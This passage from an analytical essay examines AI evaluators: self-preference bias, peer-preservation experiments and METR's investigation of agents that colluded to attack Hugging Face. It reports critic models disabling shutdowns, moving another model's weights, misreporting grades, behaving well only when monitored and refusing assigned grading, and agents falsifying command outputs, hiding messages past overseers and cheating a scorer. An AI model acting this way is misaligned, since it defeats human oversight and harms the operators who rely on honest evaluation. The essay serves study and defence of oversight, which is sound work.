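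Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the family effect shrank by 61%. Sensitivity to answer order was a worse problem, as the same judges picked a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two answers.

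Clear criteria do not always remove judges' preference for their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether an answer met one specific criterion at a time. A program could check each criterion, such as whether the answer contained a comma or whether some code passed a test. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed answers from unrelated models.

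| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the instruction-following test, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It wrongly passed so little of the other models' code that a modest number of mistakes about its own could produce its ratio of 20.

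On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, while the Llama judges showed no clear preference for themselves. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of five judges from different families on the instruction-following test. The vote reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and the quality of the judges contributed more to the reduction than the mixture of families.

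### How much of it is really preference?

Differences in answer quality can distort measurements of a judge's bias toward its own model family. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen judges favored Qwen by 16 points and Yi judges didn't favor Yi at all. But Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points.

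A model that gets a question wrong is usually a poor judge of other answers to that question, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with one addition. Where a judge had compared its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choice was not evidence of self-preference.

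Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. In one reading test, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better one, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so it was not favoring itself. On open-ended questions, a Gemma model still showed self-preference, favoring its own inferior answers by 22.9 points more than it favored those of other models.

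Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o, so their results do not overturn the 2026 findings on medical answers. But they suggest another explanation for those findings, which is that a model mistaken about a treatment will write a mistaken answer and then rank it highly. The judges that disagree may be right, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished asking doctors which answers were correct. GPT-5's leniency toward its own code could have the same cause. Pombal and colleagues found that the leniency persisted in three of four bands of difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the performance of all twelve judges, which would not detect a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5.

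Even the replacement test can't fully separate the two, because the other model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake that is easier for the judge to detect.

Self-preference is probably the smaller concern for an evaluator that passes or fails one worker's output. Khullar and colleagues found little of it when their monitors rated patches in fresh conversations, and Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked one answer against a list of criteria. Self-preference matters more when a model decides which of several competing drafters to keep.

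### Hiding who wrote it

Hiding authors' names, a common practice in human review, did not reduce AI judges' preference for their own answers in a test by Ansari and colleagues. On the same 200 questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges seem to respond to something in the answer itself, perhaps its style, its layout or the evidence it cites.

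Paraphrasing goes further because it changes wording that a judge might find familiar. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mahbub and Feng on whether synonyms and paraphrases remove self-preference. On its reading test, two of three models showed no self-preference once the judges had also seen other models' wrong answers, so paraphrasing had little preference to remove in those two. Paraphrasing also cannot remove an error that the evaluator and worker share, because a faithful paraphrase of an answer with the wrong refund keeps the mistake.

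Rewriting can even be a way to cheat. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A worker allowed to rewrite its output before submission could gain in the same way. The shop can avoid much of this problem by having the drafter fill in a form with the order number, the amount and the policy clause, which leaves little room for style.

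### When a different model helps

A different model helps most when it is about as capable as the first and misses different faults. Suppose the shop's checker misses 20% of bad refunds, and a second check by the same model brings that down to 12%. The shop could instead add a weaker model from another company that misses 40%. If the two models' misses were independent, only 8% of bad refunds would get past both. But once the correlation between their misses reached about 0.2, 12% would get past, the same as with a second check by the first model. Replacing the checker with the weaker model would double the share of bad refunds missed, from 20% to 40%.

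The developer's name is a poor guide to how correlated two models' errors are, as the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models show. The shop would do better to save the worker's real mistakes and count how many each candidate evaluator catches that the current one misses. It should also collect each evaluator's verdict before showing it the others', because models that read each other's reviews agree more without becoming more accurate.

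Giving the checker new evidence can help more than running it on a different model. With a photograph of the kettle, a checker that runs on the drafter's model can still catch a false claim that the kettle arrived cracked. The fixed cap on refunds also helps, unless the shop used the same model to turn its policy into that rule.

Even if the checker were barred from acting, it would still misread the policy. It could no longer change a refund to $68 itself, but it would still approve that figure if the drafter proposed it. This can happen even if the two agents are not colluding and do not know of each other.

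Limits so strict that an evaluator can't run tools could make shared errors harder to catch. The evaluator then has to judge a worker's code by reading it instead of running it, and reading is where it is most likely to repeat the worker's misunderstanding. A separate program can run the tests and give the evaluator the results, but whoever builds the pipeline has to choose tests that neither model wrote.

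## Evaluators that know the agent they are grading

Suppose the online shop keeps its drafting agent only as long as at least 18 of every 20 refunds are correct, and the checker grades them. The checker's instructions mention this rule, and its files show that it has worked well with the drafter for six months. Both facts could change the grade, though neither affects whether a refund is correct.

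In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher version of this situation by giving a language model a routine job that, if done honestly, would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. Every model they tested protected the other agent in some trials, though nobody had asked it to. The researchers call this peer-preservation. Berkeley RDI, the research centre behind the work, says in its newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that the term describes what the models did and does not imply that they are conscious or have real intentions.

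### A critic, a peer and a trust score

The experiments were set in a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The model under test played the critic, and the agent facing shutdown was its peer. In four of the six scenarios the critic was an evaluator that graded the peer. In the other two it managed files on a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The critic also had a record of past cooperation with the peer, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good history, 5.2 for a mixed one (which the researchers called neutral) and 2.1 for a bad one. In some trials the critic came across this record in a company file while it worked. In others its instructions also mentioned the relationship, or it retrieved a summary from its own memory before starting.

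The first version of the study covered seven models. Three were open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7), and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A later version added Claude Opus 4.5.

### How often critics protected their peers

Models protected a peer most often when they had a good history with it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the peer's weights to another server in up to 97%, according to the Fortune report *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro also disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials, as Dietrich (2026) notes in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*. These are peak figures for the two models that protected peers most, so they are weak evidence of how a typical critic behaves.

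With bad histories the rates were much lower, but all seven models still protected the peer to some degree. History mattered less for GPT 5.2, which misreported results and disabled shutdowns at moderate rates whatever the relationship. It never moved weights. GLM 4.7 mostly protected peers by misreporting, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*. Some critics protected the peer only when they had no reason to think people were watching, and otherwise followed their instructions.

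Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the job openly. It called the shutdown unethical, argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of going ahead. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why Haiku objected openly while the others mostly acted covertly.

Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% on average when it had a peer. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found similar increases in a separate experiment, from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1% to 43% for the older GPT-4o. A company that tests its evaluator alone could therefore miss behavior that appears once the evaluator joins a pipeline.

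### What a second team found

Another team repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. They tested only the kinds of behavior for which the original study reported statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, a better history again led to more protection. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates.

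Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, with differences of more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues told the second team that they had also rerun this model with their original set-up and no longer got their published figures. Google may have changed the model without changing its name. If so, the 99.7% figure comes from a version that customers can no longer use.

The second team also varied how much reasoning the models did before acting. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2 protected them less. In the Qwen3.5 family, whose models range from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to protect peers more, though not at every step up in size. A better history raised the family's rates only in some cases. A company cannot assume that a rate measured on one model, or at one setting, will hold for another.

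### Are the models loyal to their own kind?

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes Potter and colleagues as suggesting that the experimental results could reflect either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Telling these explanations apart required a test with a human in the peer's place.

The second team did so with four models, keeping the history the same but replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. The models protected the human about as often as the AI, with no statistically significant difference. The critics seem to have noticed the change, because another model that read their reports classified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

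This result counts against loyalty to AIs as the main explanation. It fits better with another explanation that Potter and colleagues offer, that safety training teaches models to avoid harm and they apply the lesson too broadly. But the comparison could have missed a real difference. With 50 runs on each side, two rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The team also ran the human version only in the setting where the critic read the history from its memory.

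Models may still favor some AIs over others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured whether five newer models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, for instance by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted this way more toward models from their own family than toward others. This is compatible with the result with human employees, since a model could treat people and unfamiliar AIs alike and still favor its own family. A model could also act this way without real concern, and Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent regard.

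The human result is mostly bad news for the shop. If its checker is reluctant to give any colleague a grade that would make the colleague lose its place, switching to a checker from another company may not help. The same reluctance could also distort the grades an AI gives human staff.

### Familiarity in people and in models

Part of this pattern is what accountants call the familiarity threat. The critics were more lenient toward peers they had worked well with, much as auditors reported slightly fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The peer's results plainly failed in these scenarios, so its record should not have mattered, though a good record can be a fair reason to give the benefit of the doubt when a case is unclear.

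A human inspector becomes familiar with a plant over months of daily contact, and a manager can undo this only by moving the inspector. The critic's familiarity came from text it had read a moment earlier. The operator can delete that text or start each grading in a new conversation without it. But anyone who can edit the text can also invent a long history of friendship in a minute, so the drafter should not be able to write to any record that the checker reads.

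Familiarity also makes human inspectors better at their work, because they come to know a plant's past faults. The critic can't learn a peer's likely mistakes from a trust score of 9.5. The shop can give the checker a list of the drafter's past errors without telling it how pleasant the drafter was to work with, a separation that a nuclear regulator can't make for its inspectors.

A bad grade also had far more severe consequences than in most audits. A factory that fails an audit may lose an order or have to fix a fire exit, while a peer that failed would be shut down. Familiarity can't explain why critics protected even peers with bad histories, but the threat of shutdown probably does. The experiments therefore seem to combine two effects, a reluctance to cause a shutdown and extra leniency toward peers with a good history.

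### Which protections needed tools

The second premise in the argument for a permanent bar was that the power to act gives an evaluator a stake in the verdict, or the means to serve a bias it already has. The six scenarios required different powers, so they give some evidence about this premise.

| The critic's task | Honest outcome | What some critics did | Did this need more than a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
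| Grade a financial report showing the peer's steady losses | The lowest grade | Gave a higher grade | No |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark | A failing score | Gave a passing score | No |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | A failing score, then shutdown | Disabled the shutdown | Yes |
| Score the answers and shut the peer down if it fails, with or without monitoring | The same conduct either way | Complied only when monitored | Partly |
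| Move recent files off a server | The peer's older weights stay behind | Moved the weights too | Yes |
| Delete files to free space on a server | The peer's weights go | Moved the weights elsewhere | Yes |

These results don't support the claim about stakes, because nobody rewarded the critics for keeping the peer running. Having tools didn't make the critics lenient either, since the critics protected peers in the two scenarios where they could do so with a grade alone.

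The evidence better supports the claim about means. The study's most extreme rates were for disabling a shutdown and moving weights, which both require the power to change something. An evaluator that can only return a verdict could have done neither. But barring evaluators from these actions would not necessarily prevent the full 97% or 99.7%. Moving and deleting files isn't evaluation, and if the evaluator can't do it, another agent or person has to. Another agent may protect the peer just as readily. A fixed program that shuts the peer down when its score is too low would avoid this problem.

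When a fixed program acts on the score, however, an evaluator can save its peer just by inflating that score. If the shop's drafter got 17 of 20 refunds right, the checker can keep it running by passing one bad refund. Seymour Cash's lenient approvals caused damage in the same way.

Taking away a critic's tools might even lead it to protect the other agent through its grades instead. To find out, researchers would have to run the same critic with and without tools and compare its scores. One test hints that the form of protection can shift while its overall rate stays about the same. The second team tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training after it had learned to use tools. The combined rate of the four protective behaviors was 16.3%, then 17.5%, then 15.1%. Over those stages, the rate of moving weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of complying only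 under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This was a single model, and training is not the same as removing tools, but the result is a reason to keep checking the grades after taking the tools away.

Refusals are a separate problem, since a checker can refuse to grade whether or not it has tools. Dietrich argues that an open refusal is safer than secret manipulation because the operator learns of the objection and can still act. Whether a refusal also protects the drafter depends on what the pipeline does when it receives no grade. The drafter keeps running if the shop switches it off only after a failing grade, but it stops if its access expires without a new passing grade.

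### Hiding the history

The simplest remedy is to keep the record of cooperation out of the evaluator's context. The lower rates with bad histories suggest that removing a good history would reduce the leniency but not end it. This evidence is indirect, because a bad history may have effects of its own, such as giving the evaluator a reason to mark the peer down.

Hiding the history may become harder as products gain memory. Berkeley RDI warns that lasting memory could strengthen peer-preservation as relationships between agents accumulate. In the replication, the smallest Qwen model read its memory in only about 46% of runs, so in the rest it did not know of any relationship. The researchers had to add a reminder, which raised the figure to 99%. The shop could deliberately keep its checker unaware by giving it no memory.

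### Hiding the agent's identity

Dietrich's *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* proposes removing model names from everything a supervising agent reads in TRUST, a pipeline that scores political statements. Three agents score each statement on scales from −2 to +2. If they disagree, each sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own.

A follow-up, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), measured how far agents shifted their scores toward the other agents' average with names visible and with names hidden. Hiding every name reduced the shift by 0.03 points in a team of three Claude agents, 0.04 in a Gemini team and 0.09 in a GPT team, but increased it by 0.03 in a mixed team. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Dietrich hid names only in the second round of scoring, almost nothing changed. Dietrich concludes that two opposite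 effects cancelled each other out, but random variation could produce the same figures. Because no agent faced shutdown, the experiment tested only whether names make agents conform, not whether names make them protective of each other.

An evaluator may also recognise an agent by its writing style after names are removed. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four model families had written texts with the names removed. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled examples. Dietrich had expected short texts written in a fixed role to reveal little about their source. A Llama model did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 39% with them. A model that can identify the source when asked may not use that knowledge when it grades.

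The experiment with human employees raises a larger doubt about this remedy. If critics protect people as readily as AI agents, the name of the peer's model can't be triggering most of the protection. Hiding names also did little to reduce self-preference, and it may well do less to reduce this protection.

### Hiding what the grade will do

The remaining option is to keep the evaluator from learning the consequences of its verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Three open models judged whether each of 1,520 fixed responses was safe. In one condition, the instructions mentioned no consequences. In the others, they added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The judges had no tools and no history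 with the model they were judging.

The added text made the judges slightly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses judged unsafe fell by about 3 percentage points on average. Their detailed results show an average drop of 2.7 points on one set of safety questions but only about half a point on the other. The largest effect on either set was on borderline responses, where one judge's rate of unsafe verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when high scores would lead to wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected judges to become stricter in that case.

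They suggest that judges avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. Another explanation is that in all three conditions a better score meant a better outcome for the model under evaluation, so a judge that favored the model would be lenient in each. But the threat of permanent withdrawal did not soften verdicts more than the threat of retraining, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to protect the model. The experiment also had no condition that added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the shift may come from the extra text.

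Gupta and colleagues searched one judge's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the effect. Song recommends that companies monitor what models write as they think, but such monitoring can miss effects like this one. It works better in some other cases. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

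The shop can easily hide the consequence from the checker by having it judge one refund at a time while a fixed program counts the passes and compares the total with 18. The checker then doesn't need to know the threshold or what happens below it. It might still find the rule if it can browse the company's files, which is one way that barring it from running tools would help. It might also guess that repeated failures lead to replacement, so a person should still recheck a random sample of its verdicts.

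### How artificial were the scenarios?

The main objection to the peer-preservation experiments is that no real evaluator works in a setting like theirs. Kahn describes earlier Google DeepMind research in which models resisted their own shutdown, but almost stopped doing so when the researchers removed language stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Companies rarely use such language in practice. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-moving scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved the weights there too.

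The scenario was still artificial, even though the tools were real. The critic found a peer's weights on a server due to be shut down, next to a record of how well the two had worked together. A company that rents its models from a developer has no weights to delete, and if a drafter fails its review, the company will more likely give it new instructions. Potter and colleagues list role-playing as a possible explanation, and a model that treats OpenBrain as fiction may protect its peer because that is how such stories usually go.

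Artificial scenarios can also make models look better than they are. The second team suggests that larger models may protect peers less partly because they are better at noticing a test. If so, their low rates of peer protection would not carry over to a pipeline they believed was real. Not every model protects its peers under test. Yang's experiment put four models in charge of shutdown decisions, and some overrode the instructions, some refused, and some complied fully.

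The rates from OpenBrain are therefore a poor guide to how often a shop's checker would spare a failing drafter. A company can measure this more directly in its own pipeline by testing the checker on refund drafts that a person has already marked as wrong. The checker could judge each draft several times in new conversations, with a good history, a bad history and no history. The company could also vary whether a fail only returns the draft or counts toward replacing the drafter.

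## METR's use of a model to investigate its own kind

In the summer of 2026, a language model helped investigate real misconduct by agents much like itself. That July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how to cheat the test's automated scorer.

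OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to get through the evidence. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

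### More than thirty years of reading

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, more than 30 years of full-time work.

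Sol was readily available to the team. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use, raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking material. The team could not use the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not explain whether they could have used another company's model. OpenAI would have had reason to keep confidential transcripts off a competitor's servers, but an open model could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

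According to the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its own analysis of the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, another developer's open model, on its own machines. The two analyses can't show which model was more lenient, because Hugging Face was studying the attackers' commands and files, while Sol was mostly reading the agents' reasoning.

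Wijk and colleagues used Sol in two stages. First, they had it search every transcript for one kind of behavior at a time, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. Sol listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents, often directing agents of their own, then read the top-rated entries and some random ones and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers ran twelve of these searches, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers didn't have time to use much of the output from three of the searches.

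### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified the recorded output of their own commands. A later sweep found this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed other cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

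Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He writes that the analysis agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that the team was missing key parts of the story until almost the end. Besides Sol, another reason for this was that the 285 or so transcripts the team had on its first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

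The analysis agents did better on questions whose answers could be checked. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the agents helped to build a method for estimating it. When the researchers hid a known time and estimated it from the times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds. They also picked 100 of the exchanged messages at random and asked an analysis agent to find each one's author. It located the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, which showed that the final set of transcripts was nearly complete. This check mattered because OpenAI had chosen the data. The researchers had no similar check for whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

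Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say that without AI they could not have done the investigation in the time they had.

### "Approval from the board"

The researchers also found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript", and they worry that its summaries made the agents look less deceptive than they were.

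In the researchers' main example, one of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, which the researchers say made its account substantially misleading.

They then asked a second analysis agent to review the episode. It replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the board and, for all the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. The "board" was the message board where the attacking agents were planning the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

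The facts the second agent itself reported contradict the excuse. Other attackers had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and if the owner had agreed to the change, stolen credentials would have been unnecessary. The second reading by the same model therefore made the account more lenient instead of correcting the first, as one would expect if the two readings had correlated errors.

A lenient reading can also be right. In another transcript, an agent planned to write some code in a way that would look "less suspicious", and an analysis agent argued that the first agent only wanted to get past an automatic filter, not to fool a person. That may well be true, but a reader who has found Sol too charitable once can't easily tell which of its other charitable readings to believe.

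### Was the shared model to blame?

Wijk and colleagues did not run another company's model on the same transcripts, so they cannot tell whether Sol was lenient because it was judging its own kind. Another model might have made the same excuses after reading the same material.

Two details suggest that Sol wasn't simply favoring its own work. In the largest set of transcripts, 1,074 came from the internal model and only 122 from Sol, so Sol was mostly judging a different model, though one from the same company. The researchers also suspect that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Exaggerating makes the incident look more alarming, so a model trying to protect the agents would have had little reason to do it. If Sol had absorbed the agents' own excitement about their project, it might both favor them and exaggerate what they did.

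A plausible cause of such absorption is that Sol was reading enormous amounts of reasoning in which agents explained to themselves why they should carry on. That could sway an evaluator running on any model. Wijk and colleagues could have tested this by giving Sol some transcripts with the reasoning removed, though that would also have removed much of the evidence about intent.

The researchers did not catch Sol in a specific lie, but they say they could not rule one out and are not confident they would have noticed it. Sol's agents had already worked with others on something they knew to be unwanted, and the researchers thought reading about this might make collusion more likely. The essay *digital pantograph* warns that a sneaky model could read a million messages from its "cousins" and report that it found nothing. Greenblatt considers sabotage less likely, writing that the team had no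 strong reason to expect it from the models they used.

### OpenAI's hold on the investigation

The researchers depended on OpenAI as well as on its model. They could request data from OpenAI but couldn't retrieve it themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in that report, while the private version had more than 100.

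METR took no payment beyond the free use of Sol. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgement calls were affected by the worry that a harsh report would discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. Embedded evaluators face the same pressure whenever a company decides whether to invite them back.

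OpenAI also supplied and configured the evaluator, which breaks Sion and April's rule that the worker's side must do neither. There is no sign that OpenAI used its position to soften the findings, and it invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. The added data changed the team's account considerably.

### The argument that evaluators will collude

Some AI safety researchers expect that sufficiently capable AI systems will protect one another from human oversight, because each would better achieve its goals by cooperating with the others than by exposing them. Applied to an evaluator and the worker it checks, the argument depends on four premises.

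1. The evaluator recognises the worker as a copy of itself or as an ally.
2. Both gain if the evaluator keeps quiet.
3. They can coordinate without a channel for messages.
4. They expect that nobody will catch them.

It is easiest to accept that agents can recognize one another. Models can sometimes identify which model family wrote a text, and the agents in the July attack readily called one another peers. Agents running on two different models worked together, so they did not have to be copies of the same model.

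It is harder to say what an evaluator would gain by covering for other agents. The attacking agents shared a practical aim. Sol classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The analysis agents had no score to protect, so they had no comparable reason to keep quiet. But some attackers gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the attempt. If Sol behaved this way as an analyst, it could cover for other agents even with nothing to gain.

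The premise about coordination draws on an idea from decision theory that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so decide to cooperate without communicating. Critics object that one player's choice does not cause the other's.

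People can also coordinate through focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether more than 20 models can coordinate this way and compares them with people. For an evaluator and a worker, the obvious focal point is for the evaluator to pass the work. But choosing the same option in a game is much easier than hiding a fault from someone who is looking for it.

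The July agents worked hard to build a communication channel, so their behavior does not show that models can collude without communicating. Wijk and colleagues did notice that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because their models and tasks were similar.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) offers some evidence that a communication channel between agents helps them collude. In an exploratory test, agents running on GPT-6-Luna were supposed to check a log before accepting a partner's work. Agents with a history of colluding accepted the work without checking the log in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memories had been wiped. When the channel was closed, the colluding agents did so in only 4 of 60. Closing a channel completely can be difficult, though, because agents may hide messages in ordinary text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*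 cites research by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, by now an old model, slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

The last premise, that the two expect not to be caught, is needed only if they collude deliberately and in secret. In *Sticky Collusion*, the agents that had accepted work without the log told an auditor that the log had not arrived, and none covered for its partner. After being told that work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 episodes. They were skipping the check more than protecting bad work. Sol's thousand pages of analysis are more worrying, because an evaluator that wanted to mislead would be unlikely to be caught in a report that nobody has time to read.

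Reading the evaluator's reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) studied nine models that set prices in markets with two or three sellers. The models' written reasoning could describe a collusive strategy accurately without flagging it as harmful. The paper concludes that regulators need to audit the prices themselves.

### Drexler's reply

The best-known reply to the collusion argument is a 2022 essay by Eric Drexler, who is known mainly for his early work on nanotechnology. He restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler points out that "AI systems will inevitably collude" is a claim about every possible arrangement of them. He can therefore refute it by showing that collusion fails in some arrangements, even if other systems do collude.

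He lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to the July attack.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The agents in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems involved | Few have to take part | Many have to take part | About 1,200 on the message board |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can carry on | One defector ruins it | One warning to a person might have ended it |
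| Similarity | They share histories and aims | They differ, or have opposed aims | Two models from one company, with similar tasks |
| Communication | Any of them can talk to any other | Information flows through narrow channels | Nearly free, once the board existed |
| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see each other's choices | Each decides once, with little in view | Repeated over several days |
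| Knowledge of the situation | They all know how things stand | They lack this shared knowledge | Widely shared on the board |

The first two conditions should have made the July agents less likely to collude, yet none of them tried to alert a person. Sol's sweep found only three to six that considered it. Having many agents seems to offer little protection by itself when they are alike and can talk freely. But none of these agents was assigned to find fault with the others, as Drexler's design would require. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone.

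Drexler proposes dividing roles among different AI systems. Some would compete to propose and criticise plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised agents would carry out the chosen plan, while different systems monitored them and reported to people. Because the monitors don't do the work they monitor, the design resembles a rule against evaluators acting, but it relies just as much on diversity and competition.

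Critics of the 2022 essay replied that copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other, and that nobody knows how to train this out of them. Drexler accepted that designers must sometimes count several copies as a single source of information. He argued that designers could still prevent the copies from sharing new information, or restart one copy from a saved state many times and ask it different questions to check whether its answers are consistent. Critics also doubted that designers could keep models ignorant of their situation when developers train them on much of the same text. One critic was convinced that large, carefully designed groups could resist collusion, but still expected two superintelligent systems in an unrestricted debate to collude.

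Drexler's argument is sound against the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it does not help someone who has already built a pipeline determine whether its agents will collude. Judged by his conditions, the METR investigation was strong in that the agents under review could influence Sol only through the records they had left behind, so the two sides could not bargain. It was clearly weak in that Sol did almost all the analysis, and the only other model named in the report, GPT-5.6 Terra, came from the same company.

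### Telling collusion from a shared mistake

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two AI systems can make matching decisions because they communicated or because a common cause shaped both decisions. The survey defines AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and warns that many proposals for overseeing AI depend on systems not cooperating. It found few studies of collusion among advanced agents, and even fewer on how to prevent it.

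An evaluator's leniency toward a worker could come from a shared error, from adopting the worker's point of view, or from collusion. Repeating the evaluation with one thing changed would help distinguish these causes. The table gives rough predictions for a case like Sol's.

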